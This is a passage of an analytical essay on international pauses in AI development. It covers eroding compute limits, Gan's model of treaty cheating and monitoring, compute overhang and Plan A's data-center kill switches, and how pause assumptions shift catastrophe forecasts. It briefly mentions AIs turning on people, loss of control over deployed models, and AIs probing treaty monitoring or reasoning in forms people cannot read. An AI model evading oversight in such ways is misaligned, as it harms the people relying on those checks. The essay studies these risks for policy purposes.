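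Barnett also thought that a long pause might require a global police state, because training gets cheaper over time. He suggested, based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, that developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million when he wrote. The MIRI draft bans only runs above that level, so it would not by itself prohibit such a system. Governments would have to lower the limit and monitor many more people, or stop the research that would make training that efficient.

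Some of the historical pauses he cites did not last. He notes that scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering. He counts the 1958 pause in nuclear testing among those that became lasting bans, but it collapsed in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests.

MIRI suggests conditions for ending its proposed pause, including a years-long record of success in alignment research. But its draft agreement has no expiry date, and either the United States or China could block an amendment to lift the restrictions. Barnett's objection therefore has merit even if both governments start with good intentions. With an expiry date, the two governments would have to agree to continue the pause, but every member would also know when to have its chips ready for a race.

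## Why a pause becomes harder to hold over time

A training limit gets weaker every year, because better methods let developers build a more capable system with the same amount of computing power. Governments may also have less time to respond to a violation over time, and if the pause collapses late, developers could have far more chips to race with than if it collapses early.

### How a fixed training limit loses force

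The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, 1,000 times the limit. If methods improve threefold a year, the same system would take a third as much compute after one year and a ninth as much after two. After 6.3 years it would fit under the limit, and anyone could build it legally.

In general, the limit lasts for ln(gap)/ln(yearly gain) years. The last column of the table shows how low the limit would have to be after five years to keep the gap at 1,000.

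| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a permitted run is enough | Limit needed after five years, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 26 | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 6.3 | 4.1 × 10²¹ |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 10¹⁹ |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |

A typical published estimate of progress is threefold, and Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold. The first row shows what threefold progress would fall to if an agreement slowed research on methods to about a quarter of its normal speed.

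The 60-fold figure in the last row applies to a different situation, because it describes how quickly developers catch up with existing models. Developers couldn't learn from a dangerous system that nobody had built. They could still learn from the best models in use before the pause, though, so a fixed limit might soon stop preventing small companies from reproducing those models. The 60-fold rate also can't last long, because after five years the limit would equal about three seconds of work for one H100.

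The size of the gap is as uncertain as the rate of progress. If progress is threefold per year, each factor of 10 in the gap adds about two years to how long a limit lasts. An agency that assumed a gap of 1,000 would expect its limit to last about six years, but the limit would last only about four if the true gap were 100.

### Lowering the limit

An agency can preserve the gap by cutting the limit as fast as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, it would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²¹ within 6.3 years. A single H100 could complete a run of that size in about 23 days. The number of chips people may own without monitoring would also have to fall. The MIRI draft sets it at 16 H100-equivalents, and a thousandth of that is roughly the computing power of the graphics chip in a gaming laptop.

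According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A predicts that governments will face the problem of regulating consumer electronics if the output of consumer hardware approaches about twice its current level. They might have to sell a fixed number of tradable permits for consumer chips, or make manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. At present growth rates, output would reach that level in the mid-2030s, midway through the deal. An economic boom driven by AI would make this happen sooner.

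Public support for a pause might not last. A 2023 Astral Codex Ten post expressed doubt that people who dislike AI would back a ban once it affected their laptops and gaming computers. An online forecasting tool tried on the blog predicted transformative AI in 2040, and even drastic limits on compute could delay it only until 2070.

Political and practical obstacles would appear well before the limit was low enough to cover laptops. The agency has to know how much methods have improved, but it can't know this if a company keeps its best methods secret. Each cut would also outlaw some training that had been legal the year before, including work on harmless models. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could block any cut meant to last more than thirty days. A lower limit also achieves little if inspectors can't find the small clusters that could be used to break it.

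Slowing research makes these cuts much easier. If progress is 1.3-fold a year, the limit would have to fall less than fourfold over five years, compared with 243-fold if progress is threefold a year. How long a compute limit lasts therefore depends mostly on the rules about research, which are the hardest to check.

### Why a violator catches up faster each year

Even without better methods, a pause can weaken if the stock of chips keeps growing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind, which both pause once the leader has an AI that automates machine-learning engineering. Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, research would resume at twice its earlier speed after a one-year pause and at four times that speed after two years.

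A follower that cheats does its own research and also copies from the leader. Each month, copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u)/δ

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research at the start. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, u is about 3.9. The follower then moves at 60 percent of its initial speed when half of the gap remains, and at 20 percent just before it draws level. A paused leader therefore stays ahead for about twice as long as its lead suggests.

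Growth in compute speeds up the follower's own research but not its copying. The time it needs to catch up therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. The gap between the countries stays the same, so tracking the gap alone would not reveal this change.

### When both governments would accept the agreement

Gan then asks whether two self-interested governments would sign and comply. The table shows how one country's payoff depends on what it and its rival do.

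| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

To get these numbers, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control over the future is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one of them breaks out unopposed. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. When both pause, each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

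Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing regardless of what the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. Monitoring gives the compliant country a chance to discover a violation and restart before its rival catches up. If it does, the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of timely discovery is p, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which is less than the 2.5 from complying once p exceeds 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. At that threshold, an attempted breakout still has a 68 percent chance of success.

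The required monitoring depends on the response window, the time in which a discovery is still useful. If inspectors discover an ongoing violation at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A 32 percent chance requires m = 0.383/w. For a 12-month window, m has to be 0.032, which means violations would go unnoticed for an average of 31 months. Halving the window doubles the required rate.

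Monitoring also has to cost each country less than it gains from cooperating. In the example, monitoring at a rate of m per month costs each country 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 per month. That rate deters cheating only if catch-up time is at least 6.9 months. Catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from cooperating.

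| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Discoveries a month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race for a payoff of 1.0 than pay for the inspections.

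An agreement that passes this test might still not make anyone feel safe. With the highest rate of monitoring both countries would pay for, inspectors have a 49 percent chance of catching a breakout in time when the pause begins and a 38 percent chance a year later. To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent, a government would need six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires, which would cost more than three times what either side would accept.

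Gan finds several ways to extend the agreement. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, cooperation becomes less risky and so more valuable, and it lasts until month 25.5. The size of that benefit is illustrative, because Gan applies a 32 percent cut in risk from a simulation to the assumed 10 percent risk. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. By then, so little of the 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

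A pause ends sooner if the leader is slow to respond to a violation. Cooperation ends in month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its research after discovering a violation, and in month 10.9 if it needs two. A seven-month response, like the one in the enforcement example, would rule out an agreement from the start. But restarting a country's own research should take less time than getting a council to agree on sanctions.

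### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control, so the 18.9 months should not be taken as a forecast. Small changes to these values can change the result greatly. If the leader expected to win 55 percent of the control in an open race instead of 50 percent, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. At 60 percent, it would last less than three months.

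The risk of catastrophe matters even more. The scenario behind the model is far more dangerous than the payoff table assumes. When Gan uses the scenario's risks instead, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and cooperation works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version of the scenario, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only a few days.

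The model also counts a country as having lost once its rival passes it, even if the lead is temporary. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader. But if the leader pauses for all 36 months and then restarts, it still reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research is much slower. A breakout would be decisive only if the follower could use its lead while it lasted, for example to attack or to sabotage the leader's data centers.

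Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. This favors the agreement, because the leader's compute is growing too. If 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the follower's time to respond shrinks faster than the leader's, and cooperation ends in month 12.4.

Some of the model's omissions make an agreement look easier than it would be. For example, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and inspections reveal no military secrets. Other omissions make it look harder, because the only punishment is a restart, with no sanctions, and governments can't renegotiate or build trust by renewing the agreement. Mutual racing remains a stable outcome even when cooperation is possible, so the model shows when an agreement could work but not that governments would choose it.

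### If compute is frozen too

In Gan's model, a pause can last only so long because compute keeps growing. If an agreement also froze compute, a follower would need about 15 months to catch up by Gan's equation, whether it began cheating in the first year or the tenth. That is well above 6.9 months, so the agreement could last indefinitely.

However, better methods could again make the pause harder to hold over time. Gan's model has no separate term for methods that other people discover during the pause. If such methods speed up a cheater's research as extra compute would, and the payoffs, monitoring cost and six-month lag stay the same, the equation gives the following rough dates.

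| What grows during the pause | When cooperation stops paying |
|---|---|
| Compute doubles every six months | Month 18.9 |
| Compute is frozen, and methods improve 3 times a year | About 2 years |
| Compute is frozen, and methods improve 1.3 times a year | About 10 years |
| Neither grows | Never |

Freezing chips while research continues at full speed would delay AI development by only about six months. A long pause would have to restrict both, although the two restrictions reinforce each other, because researchers with fewer chips find fewer improvements. This effect could be large even if compute growth only slows. In a model by Whitfill and colleagues that uses OpenAI's spending projections, slower compute growth delays the first AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033.

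By the same calculation, Plan A's agreement would remain worthwhile for longer than 18.9 months, because the plan has compute growing by a factor of only 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040, much more slowly than in Gan's model. At the middle of that range, the agreement would stop being worthwhile after a little over five years, just longer than the planned five-year pause.

But Plan A also makes the two countries more alike, which shortens the response window. Forethought reports that in 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent, and both would know the same published methods. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. With the original monitoring cost, an agreement with such a rival could not begin. If the rivals were level, a cheater would be ahead immediately, and the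 agreement could start only if the cheater needed at least 6.9 months of full-speed work to gain a decisive lead.

A freeze would be expensive because companies also use chips to serve customers. Inference-only chips like those in the hardwired pause might avoid much of this cost by letting services expand while adding less to a cheater's research capacity.

### What happens to the extra compute when a pause ends

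A compute overhang is computing capacity that builds up during a pause and that developers can use quickly when the pause ends. The worry, which dates from the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten reviewed, is that a pause on training might slow research on methods a little while hardware kept improving. The world would then get one much more capable model at the end, instead of a series of slightly better models whose faults people could find and fix one at a time.

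Under Gan's assumptions, compute would grow about a thousandfold during a five-year pause. Research would then resume at 32 times its old speed, so a year of normal progress would take about 11 days. Compute may not grow that fast during a pause, because companies buy many of their chips to train new models. How much compute built up would depend on customers' demand for existing models.

The historical evidence is weak. Treaties limited the great powers' warships between the world wars, and most of those limits lapsed in 1936. Total tonnage seems to have rebounded in the American navy and perhaps in the Italian one, but not in the others.

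A faster restart isn't always more dangerous. Gan points out in the earlier paper on pacing that a company that resumes with more chips spends less time at each risky level of capability. Over the 18-month stretch in Gan's model, this benefit outweighs the added exposure during the pause if the pause begins before month 12.8. This result assumes that the danger of advancing is proportional to speed. If a company that moves ten times as fast makes more than ten times as many serious mistakes per month, the overhang could make even an early pause harmful.

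### Plan A's dry tinder

Plan A deliberately creates a large overhang by holding back methods while compute grows. Tom Davidson of Forethought compares the new data centers to dry tinder that people stack beside a fire they have only just stopped. Under the plan, the world's compute would be about 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040.

How much faster a race would then be depends on how strongly compute speeds up research. Davidson cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes the final stretch to superintelligence five times as fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, guessed three times in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, which is very close to the 3.2 times given by the square-root rule. The table shows how long it would take, after the deal broke down, to cover a stretch that would have taken a year in 2030.

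| When the deal breaks down | Three times as fast per tenfold compute | Five times as fast per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 4.5 days | 14 hours |

One reader of Forethought's post objected that a year of research can't shrink to a day, because some experiments take a week however many chips a company has. This is a strong objection to the most extreme figures. If only 5 percent of the year's work had to happen in sequence at normal speed, the whole year's research would take at least 18 days, though that would still leave governments very little time to respond.

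The overhang would harm safety more than it would shorten the delay. If the deal collapsed in 2033 with a year of normal progress still to go, superintelligence would arrive at most a year earlier than it would have without the extra compute, so most of the three-year delay since 2030 would remain. But people would lose the chance to test each new system before the next one arrived.

Davidson adds that unused methods would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies publish their discoveries and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use, so a country that left the deal could apply all the forbidden ones at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to race. Each might fear that another would start first, and that fear alone could cause the deal to collapse.

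He doesn't think this is reason enough to reject the plan. If an uncontrolled race is almost certain to end in disaster, making it faster adds little risk. The overhang is a much more serious drawback if a chip shortage would otherwise have kept AI progress slow, because Plan A would then create the danger it was meant to prevent.

### Destroying the new data centers

Kokotajlo accepts that the overhang is a problem. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he describes reversibility as one of Plan A's four principles, meaning that if the deal breaks down, the data centers built since it began should be destroyed so that a race would restart with roughly the compute of 2029.

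Plan A includes an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side would hold kill switches for the other's new data centers. In case someone had tampered with the switches, the United States would also build its data centers in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and China would build its own in Canada for the same reason. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A could work without this arrangement but would be riskier. He argues that frightened governments might otherwise fire missiles at each other's data centers, and that switches would give them a less dangerous way to shut them down.

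Forethought's critique gives reasons to doubt that the arrangement would work. If a race lasts only weeks, inspectors have to discover it within days, and a cheater could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. The cheater could also copy its new model elsewhere before the other side acted, or send troops to defend its data centers.

Davidson's main concern is that governments would not go through with destroying each other's data centers. Suppose the United States cheated. China could destroy the American data centers, but it would have to expect to lose its own. Both countries would then fall back on older chips they had kept in storage, and the American advantage in number of chips would grow from less than twofold to tenfold. Because this would weaken China's position in the race that followed, China might prefer to start racing while it still had all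 its chips.

Destroying the data centers alone would not be enough, because a country with advanced robots and chip factories could soon rebuild them. Plan A would make the robots and factories easy to destroy too, but by then they would make up most of the economy, so people might hesitate to destroy them. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy most of the world's industry.

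Where to put the data centers is another difficulty. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers put there because Canada is an easy target. The post describes this as one of the easier problems, as long as Canada profits.

The need for such measures depends on how likely the deal is to collapse. If, for illustration, it had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57 percent chance of surviving the eleven years from 2029 to 2040. It would also have to survive at least two American presidential elections. A new president might not share the fear of AI that led to the deal, especially if the deal had worked and nothing had gone wrong.

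### Pausing hardware first

Davidson leans toward the opposite order, in which governments would stop building chip factories and data centers and let AI advance slowly through better methods. If the deal collapsed, countries would have few spare chips and could add more only as fast as factories could make them. They would still have any methods the agreement had kept out of use.

This approach has two drawbacks. Better methods leak to covert projects more easily than chips do, and they may produce AI that is harder to supervise. When compute is scarce, developers have more reason to use smaller models that reason in strings of numbers people can't interpret, instead of large models that reason in ordinary language.

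Davidson would reduce the leaks by tightening security, favoring methods that work only at large scale, and designing software that runs poorly on the chips a covert project is likely to have. He isn't sure which order is safer, but argues that starting with a hardware pause keeps more options open. If reading the models' reasoning turned out to be essential, governments could allow more chips later, although building them would take time. A government that began with Plan A and changed its mind would have to persuade companies to destroy profitable data centers and factories.

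## How assumptions about effectiveness change predictions

Any forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, or of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, depends partly on whether governments slow AI down. To include a possible pause, a forecaster needs four estimates:

1. the chance that governments make an agreement
2. the slowdown factor while it holds
3. how long it holds
4. how fast AI advances afterwards

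Two forecasters can disagree about all four and still publish the same date.

### A ten-year pause that may break down

Suppose governments agree to a ten-year pause that slows AI development tenfold, and the agreement breaks down at a constant yearly rate h. The chance that it still holds after t years is e^(−ht), so a pause planned for T years lasts (1 − e^(−hT))/h years on average. With h = 0.1, or roughly a one in ten chance of collapse each year, the average is 6.3 years. A tenfold slowdown delays AI by nine tenths of that time, or 5.7 years on average.

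| Breakdown rate | Chance of lasting ten years | Average duration in years | Average delay, tenfold slowdown | Average delay, twofold slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 6.3 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Once a pause is this strict, making it last longer adds more delay than making it stricter. At a breakdown rate of 0.1, raising the slowdown from tenfold to a hundredfold adds about seven months of delay, while halving the breakdown rate adds about 17 months.

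These figures assume that the system is too far away to arrive during the pause, which is often untrue when the slowdown is weak. If a system is one year away, a twofold slowdown lets it arrive after two years, so the delay can't exceed one year. With h = 0.1, the average delay is then about 11 months instead of 3.2 years.

The constant breakdown rate is also a simplification. An agreement might become more fragile as compute grows, as in Gan's agreement game, or more stable as inspectors gain experience.

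The chance of an agreement matters as much as any assumption about its effectiveness. If the first agreement has a 20 percent chance of being made, the mean delay falls from 5.7 years to 1.1. The median delay is zero, because there is an 80 percent chance of no agreement.

### Faster or slower progress afterwards

The predictions so far assume that progress returns to its normal speed when the pause ends. A compute overhang could make it faster than normal, while lasting domestic rules or lost investment could keep it slower. The table shows the delay from a tenfold slowdown that ends after 6.3 years, for systems that were two or five years of normal progress away when the slowdown began.

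| Progress after the pause | Delay for a system two years away | Delay for a system five years away |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of normal speed | 6.4 years | 7.9 years |
| Normal speed | 5.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Twice normal speed | 5.0 years | 3.5 years |
| Ten times normal speed | 4.5 years | 1.8 years |
| Instant | 4.3 years | 1.3 years |

A rebound can only speed up the work that remains when the pause ends. It therefore makes up little of the delay to a system that was already close, but can make up most of the delay to a distant one. Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon can worry less about how a rebound would affect when it arrives, though they may still worry about how a rebound would affect safety.

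### How one number hides a disagreement

The three forecasters below all expect an average delay of 1.1 years, assuming no rebound.

| Forecaster | Chance of an agreement | Slowdown factor | Breakdown rate | Average delay if there is an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 10 | 0.1 | 5.7 years |
| Second | 40% | 10 | 0.3 | 2.9 years |
| Third | 36% | 2 | 0.1 | 3.2 years |

If the United States and China signed such an agreement tomorrow, the first forecaster would add 4.6 years to the expected date, the second 1.7 and the third 2.0. They would also need different evidence to change their minds. Better methods for finding hidden data centers might persuade the third forecaster that the slowdown would be larger, but would be less likely to sway the second, who expects politics to end the agreement early.

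A median date shows even less than a mean about how effective an agreement is assumed to be. Suppose that without an agreement superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, so the median is five years away. A 20 percent chance of an agreement that moves every date back by 5.7 years would raise the median to 6.1 years. If the agreement moved every date back by fifty years, the median would still rise only to 6.25 years.

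The four estimates also affect one another. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country that builds superintelligence first runs a 50 percent risk of extinction, a rival that builds it first creates a 60 percent risk, and mutual restraint leaves a 10 percent risk. With numbers like these, each country may prefer restraint as long as the other holds back. Suppose a country values a future led by its rival half as much as one it leads itself, and a shared future midway between them. If its rival held back, the country would race only if it expected mutual restraint to leave an extinction risk above one third. Governments that doubt a pause would work are therefore less likely to agree to one, so a forecaster who lowers the second estimate should usually lower the first.

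### Forecasts with and without an agreement

An unconditional forecast averages over everything governments might do. A conditional forecast assumes a particular event, such as a treaty, and readers who confuse the two can count the delay from a pause twice. Suppose a forecaster's mean date is the start of 2032, which already includes a 20 percent chance that a treaty causes a 5.7-year delay. The mean date would then be late 2030 without a treaty and mid-2036 with one. A reader who mistakes 2032 for the date without a treaty and adds 5.7 years gets late 2037.

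The AI Futures Project's timeline forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so they apply only if there is no effective pause. Gan reports the group's forecasts for how long it will take to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms top human experts. The shortest median is 9 months and the longest is 18. The 90th percentiles are much later, between 3.6 and 15.5 years, so the technical uncertainty alone could be larger than the delay from a successful ten-year pause.

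Plan A, by contrast, assumes that governments make the deal and keep it long enough to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", so 2040 shouldn't be read as the date the group expects.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the scenario's writers give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance. Multiplying that by a ten-year delay gives a mean delay of six months to two years. If the deal also had a breakdown rate of 0.1 per year and there were no rebound, the mean would fall to between four and fifteen months.

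Kokotajlo's conditional and unconditional forecasts also differ on safety. He thinks researchers would probably learn to control advanced AI if the world carried out Plan A very well, but all things considered, he doesn't expect them to manage it in time. Even under Plan A, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent. Under current conditions, he thinks it is more likely than not that AIs would turn on people. If, for illustration, that means a 60 percent chance of catastrophe without the plan, a 5 to 20 percent chance that Plan A happens lowers the overall risk only to between 51 and 58 percent.

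Conditional forecasts can mislead as well, because governments are more likely to sign a treaty when AI looks dangerous. Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely. In the dangerous kind, AI has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without a treaty, and governments have a 40 percent chance of signing one. In the safer kind, those chances are 10 percent and 5 percent. If a treaty halves the risk in both kinds, the average risk is 27 percent in worlds with a treaty and 29 percent in worlds without one, so the treaty appears almost useless even though it halves the risk in each kind of world.

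Researchers could describe one state of the world on a given date and ask experts for two forecasts from there, one with a treaty and one without. They should also ask how long the treaty would last and how much it would slow progress. Otherwise, one expert may imagine a strict ban and another a weak promise, and their answers won't be comparable.

### From delay to catastrophe

Gan's simulations estimate how a pause changes the risk of catastrophe. In the simulations, a country's AI can cause a catastrophe if people lose control of a model already in use, or if training produces a stronger model whose properties nobody yet understands. Safety research reduces both risks. A year of it at the usual effort cuts the risk at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been. A pause gives researchers more time for this work and frees compute for it.

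The table shows the chance of a global catastrophe under two assumptions about how the danger ends. A country finishes when its AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

| What the two countries do | The first country to finish ends all danger | Each country is dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | Not given |
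| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The first column is based on the assumption that the winner also makes the other country's AI safe, for example through a defensive intervention. In the second, the follower still has to go through its own most dangerous stage. A 24-month pause therefore cuts the risk by 73 percentage points under the first assumption, from 80 to 7 percent, but by only 20 under the second, from 99 to 79 percent. The 80 percent risk without a pause and the 79 percent risk with one rest on different assumptions, so comparing them does not show the pause's effect.

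The gap is so wide partly because the follower learns slowly about safety. Gan assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows at half the leader's normal rate, so in a 24-month pause it learns only what the leader would normally learn in 12. This matters a great deal if each country has to make its own AI safe. When the leader alone pauses for 12 months, the risk under the second assumption falls from 94 to 62 percent if the follower's safety research matches the leader's normal pace, and to 47 percent if the follower keeps its slower program but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. An agreement to share safety research would therefore make the outcome depend less on what the winner does.

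The first assumption is a strong one, because the winner would have to stop or neutralize its rival's AI quickly without causing a catastrophe itself. Anyone who quotes the 7 percent figure should therefore mention that it depends on this intervention.

Rules can lower or raise the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether they cover both countries. Gan tests a domestic rule that slows development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But if the follower keeps racing, the global risk rises from 80 to 97 percent under the first assumption. The ceiling slows the leader late, when AI is most capable, and gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level. A rule that limits researchers to older models also raises the global risk, to 87 percent. Under the second assumption, the global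 risk is 99 percent both in a race and with the ceiling, and 97 percent with the rule on older models.

All of these results are illustrative. The 75 percent risk for a single country at full speed and the 18-month length of the dangerous stretch both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from data. If the stretch lasts 36 months instead, racing carries an 87 percent risk, and a 24-month mutual pause lowers it to 26 percent, compared with 7 percent for an 18-month stretch.

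The simulated pauses also assume that both countries comply. If governments have a 20 percent chance of making a 24-month agreement and otherwise race, the overall risk is 65 percent if every agreement holds, and 73 percent if half fail immediately and lead to a race. A pause that is very effective in a simulation can therefore change an unconditional forecast only modestly.

### When waiting is worth it

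Other models estimate how much risk is worth accepting for the benefits of advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the point of view of people alive today. He assumes that without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them an average of about 1,400 more years.

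Compared with never launching superintelligence, launching it now would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97 percent, because the 40 years people would have left without it are about 3 percent of the 1,400 they would have if the launch succeeded. If success gave people only 60 years, the threshold would be 33 percent. These thresholds don't show that such a risk is acceptable when people could wait for a safer launch.

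Bostrom therefore also calculates the best time to launch. Let p₀ be the risk of an immediate launch, r the rate at which safety work lowers it, m₀ the death rate today and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

whenever this is above zero. Waiting makes a launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The table gives the best delay for several cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

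| Yearly cut in risk from safety work | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The online version prints 14.3 years where the table has 31, but Bostrom's formula gives 31.) Long delays are best only when the initial risk is high and safety work is neither very fast nor almost useless. The results also depend on how much people value the distant future. If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety work cuts it by 1 percent a year, discounting the future by 3 percent a year changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

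How fast the risk falls during a pause depends on what people do with the time. One reader of Plan A wanted a pause of several decades so that people could become more intelligent before building superintelligence. One of the plan's writers replied that raising intelligence worldwide within 30 years would be almost impossible. If he is right, a long pause would have to reduce risk mainly through safety research or better institutions.

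Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers build a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself and get its help. He therefore favors moving quickly to that point and pausing there, usually for months or a few years. But a covert project would also have the least work left at that point, so it may be a bad time to rely on an international pause.

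### Adding breakdown to Bostrom's model

Bostrom's calculations assume that someone can choose the launch date. For the four estimates, this means the pause is certain to happen, nobody launches during it, and it ends on the chosen date without a rebound. He lists fourteen ways a real pause could backfire, including covert projects, overhang and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. He considers a pause by a single leading developer relatively attractive, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. An international ban could last longer, but it might never end or might leave only cheaters building AI. He gives no probabilities for these problems, so they don't affect the delays in the table.

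His formulas can include one of them. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years, while an immediate launch gives people an average of 700 more years of life. The next table shows how many years they can expect from a plan to wait 9.4 years if the pause might collapse and someone would then launch at once.

| Breakdown rate | Average years of life if safety gains survive the collapse | Average years of life if the collapse returns the risk to 50% |
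|---|---|---|
| 0 | 910 | 910 |
| 0.1 | 863 | 745 |
| 0.3 | 809 | 673 |

The case for a fragile pause depends heavily on the fourth estimate, what happens after the pause ends. If the safety gains last, even a fragile pause is better than none. But if a collapse would start a race careless enough to undo those gains, a pause with a breakdown rate of 0.3 is slightly worse than launching immediately.

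How long a delay can be justified also depends on whether we count only people alive today. Bostrom does, leaving the interests of future generations to later work, and Haggstrom notes in *full speed ahead* that this focus is uncharacteristic of him. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, so counting them could justify much longer delays. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from that point of view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

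Delay has a downside from that point of view too, because superintelligence might protect people from other threats to their survival, such as engineered pandemics. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs that protection against the danger of deploying superintelligence. In this model, waiting makes sense only while each extra year lowers the danger of deployment by more than it adds in risk from other threats.

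### A permanent shutdown

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) compares using advanced AI with shutting it down permanently. In one version, AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time, immediate risk of killing everyone. The highest risk worth taking depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds about the same amount of well-being, the limit is 35 percent. If well-being instead levels off as income rises, the limit falls to 4.9 percent, or to 1.9 percent if it levels off faster.

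If AI also halves the death rate, the three limits rise sharply, to 57, 29 and 26.5 percent, because longer lives don't lose value in the model the way extra income does. This is one reason Jones can seem much more cautious than Bostrom, for whom the main benefit of AI is longer life.

Jones assumes that a shutdown would work completely and last forever. He leaves out how governments could achieve it and how waiting could improve safety, though he acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until researchers can make it less risky. In a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses. He later found an error in his code, and the corrected version favors a pause in some cases.

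Jones's limits change if a ban might fail. Suppose a ban has a chance f of failing, and that someone less careful then builds AI with a risk of d. If L is Jones's limit for a perfect ban, the new limit is (1 − f) × L + f × d, ignoring any time gained before the ban fails. If L is 4.9 percent, f is 50 percent and d is 20 percent, the limit rises to about 12 percent. A government that thought its own developers could keep the risk to 8 percent would then choose a ban if it expected the ban to hold, but would build AI if it thought the ban had an even chance of failing.
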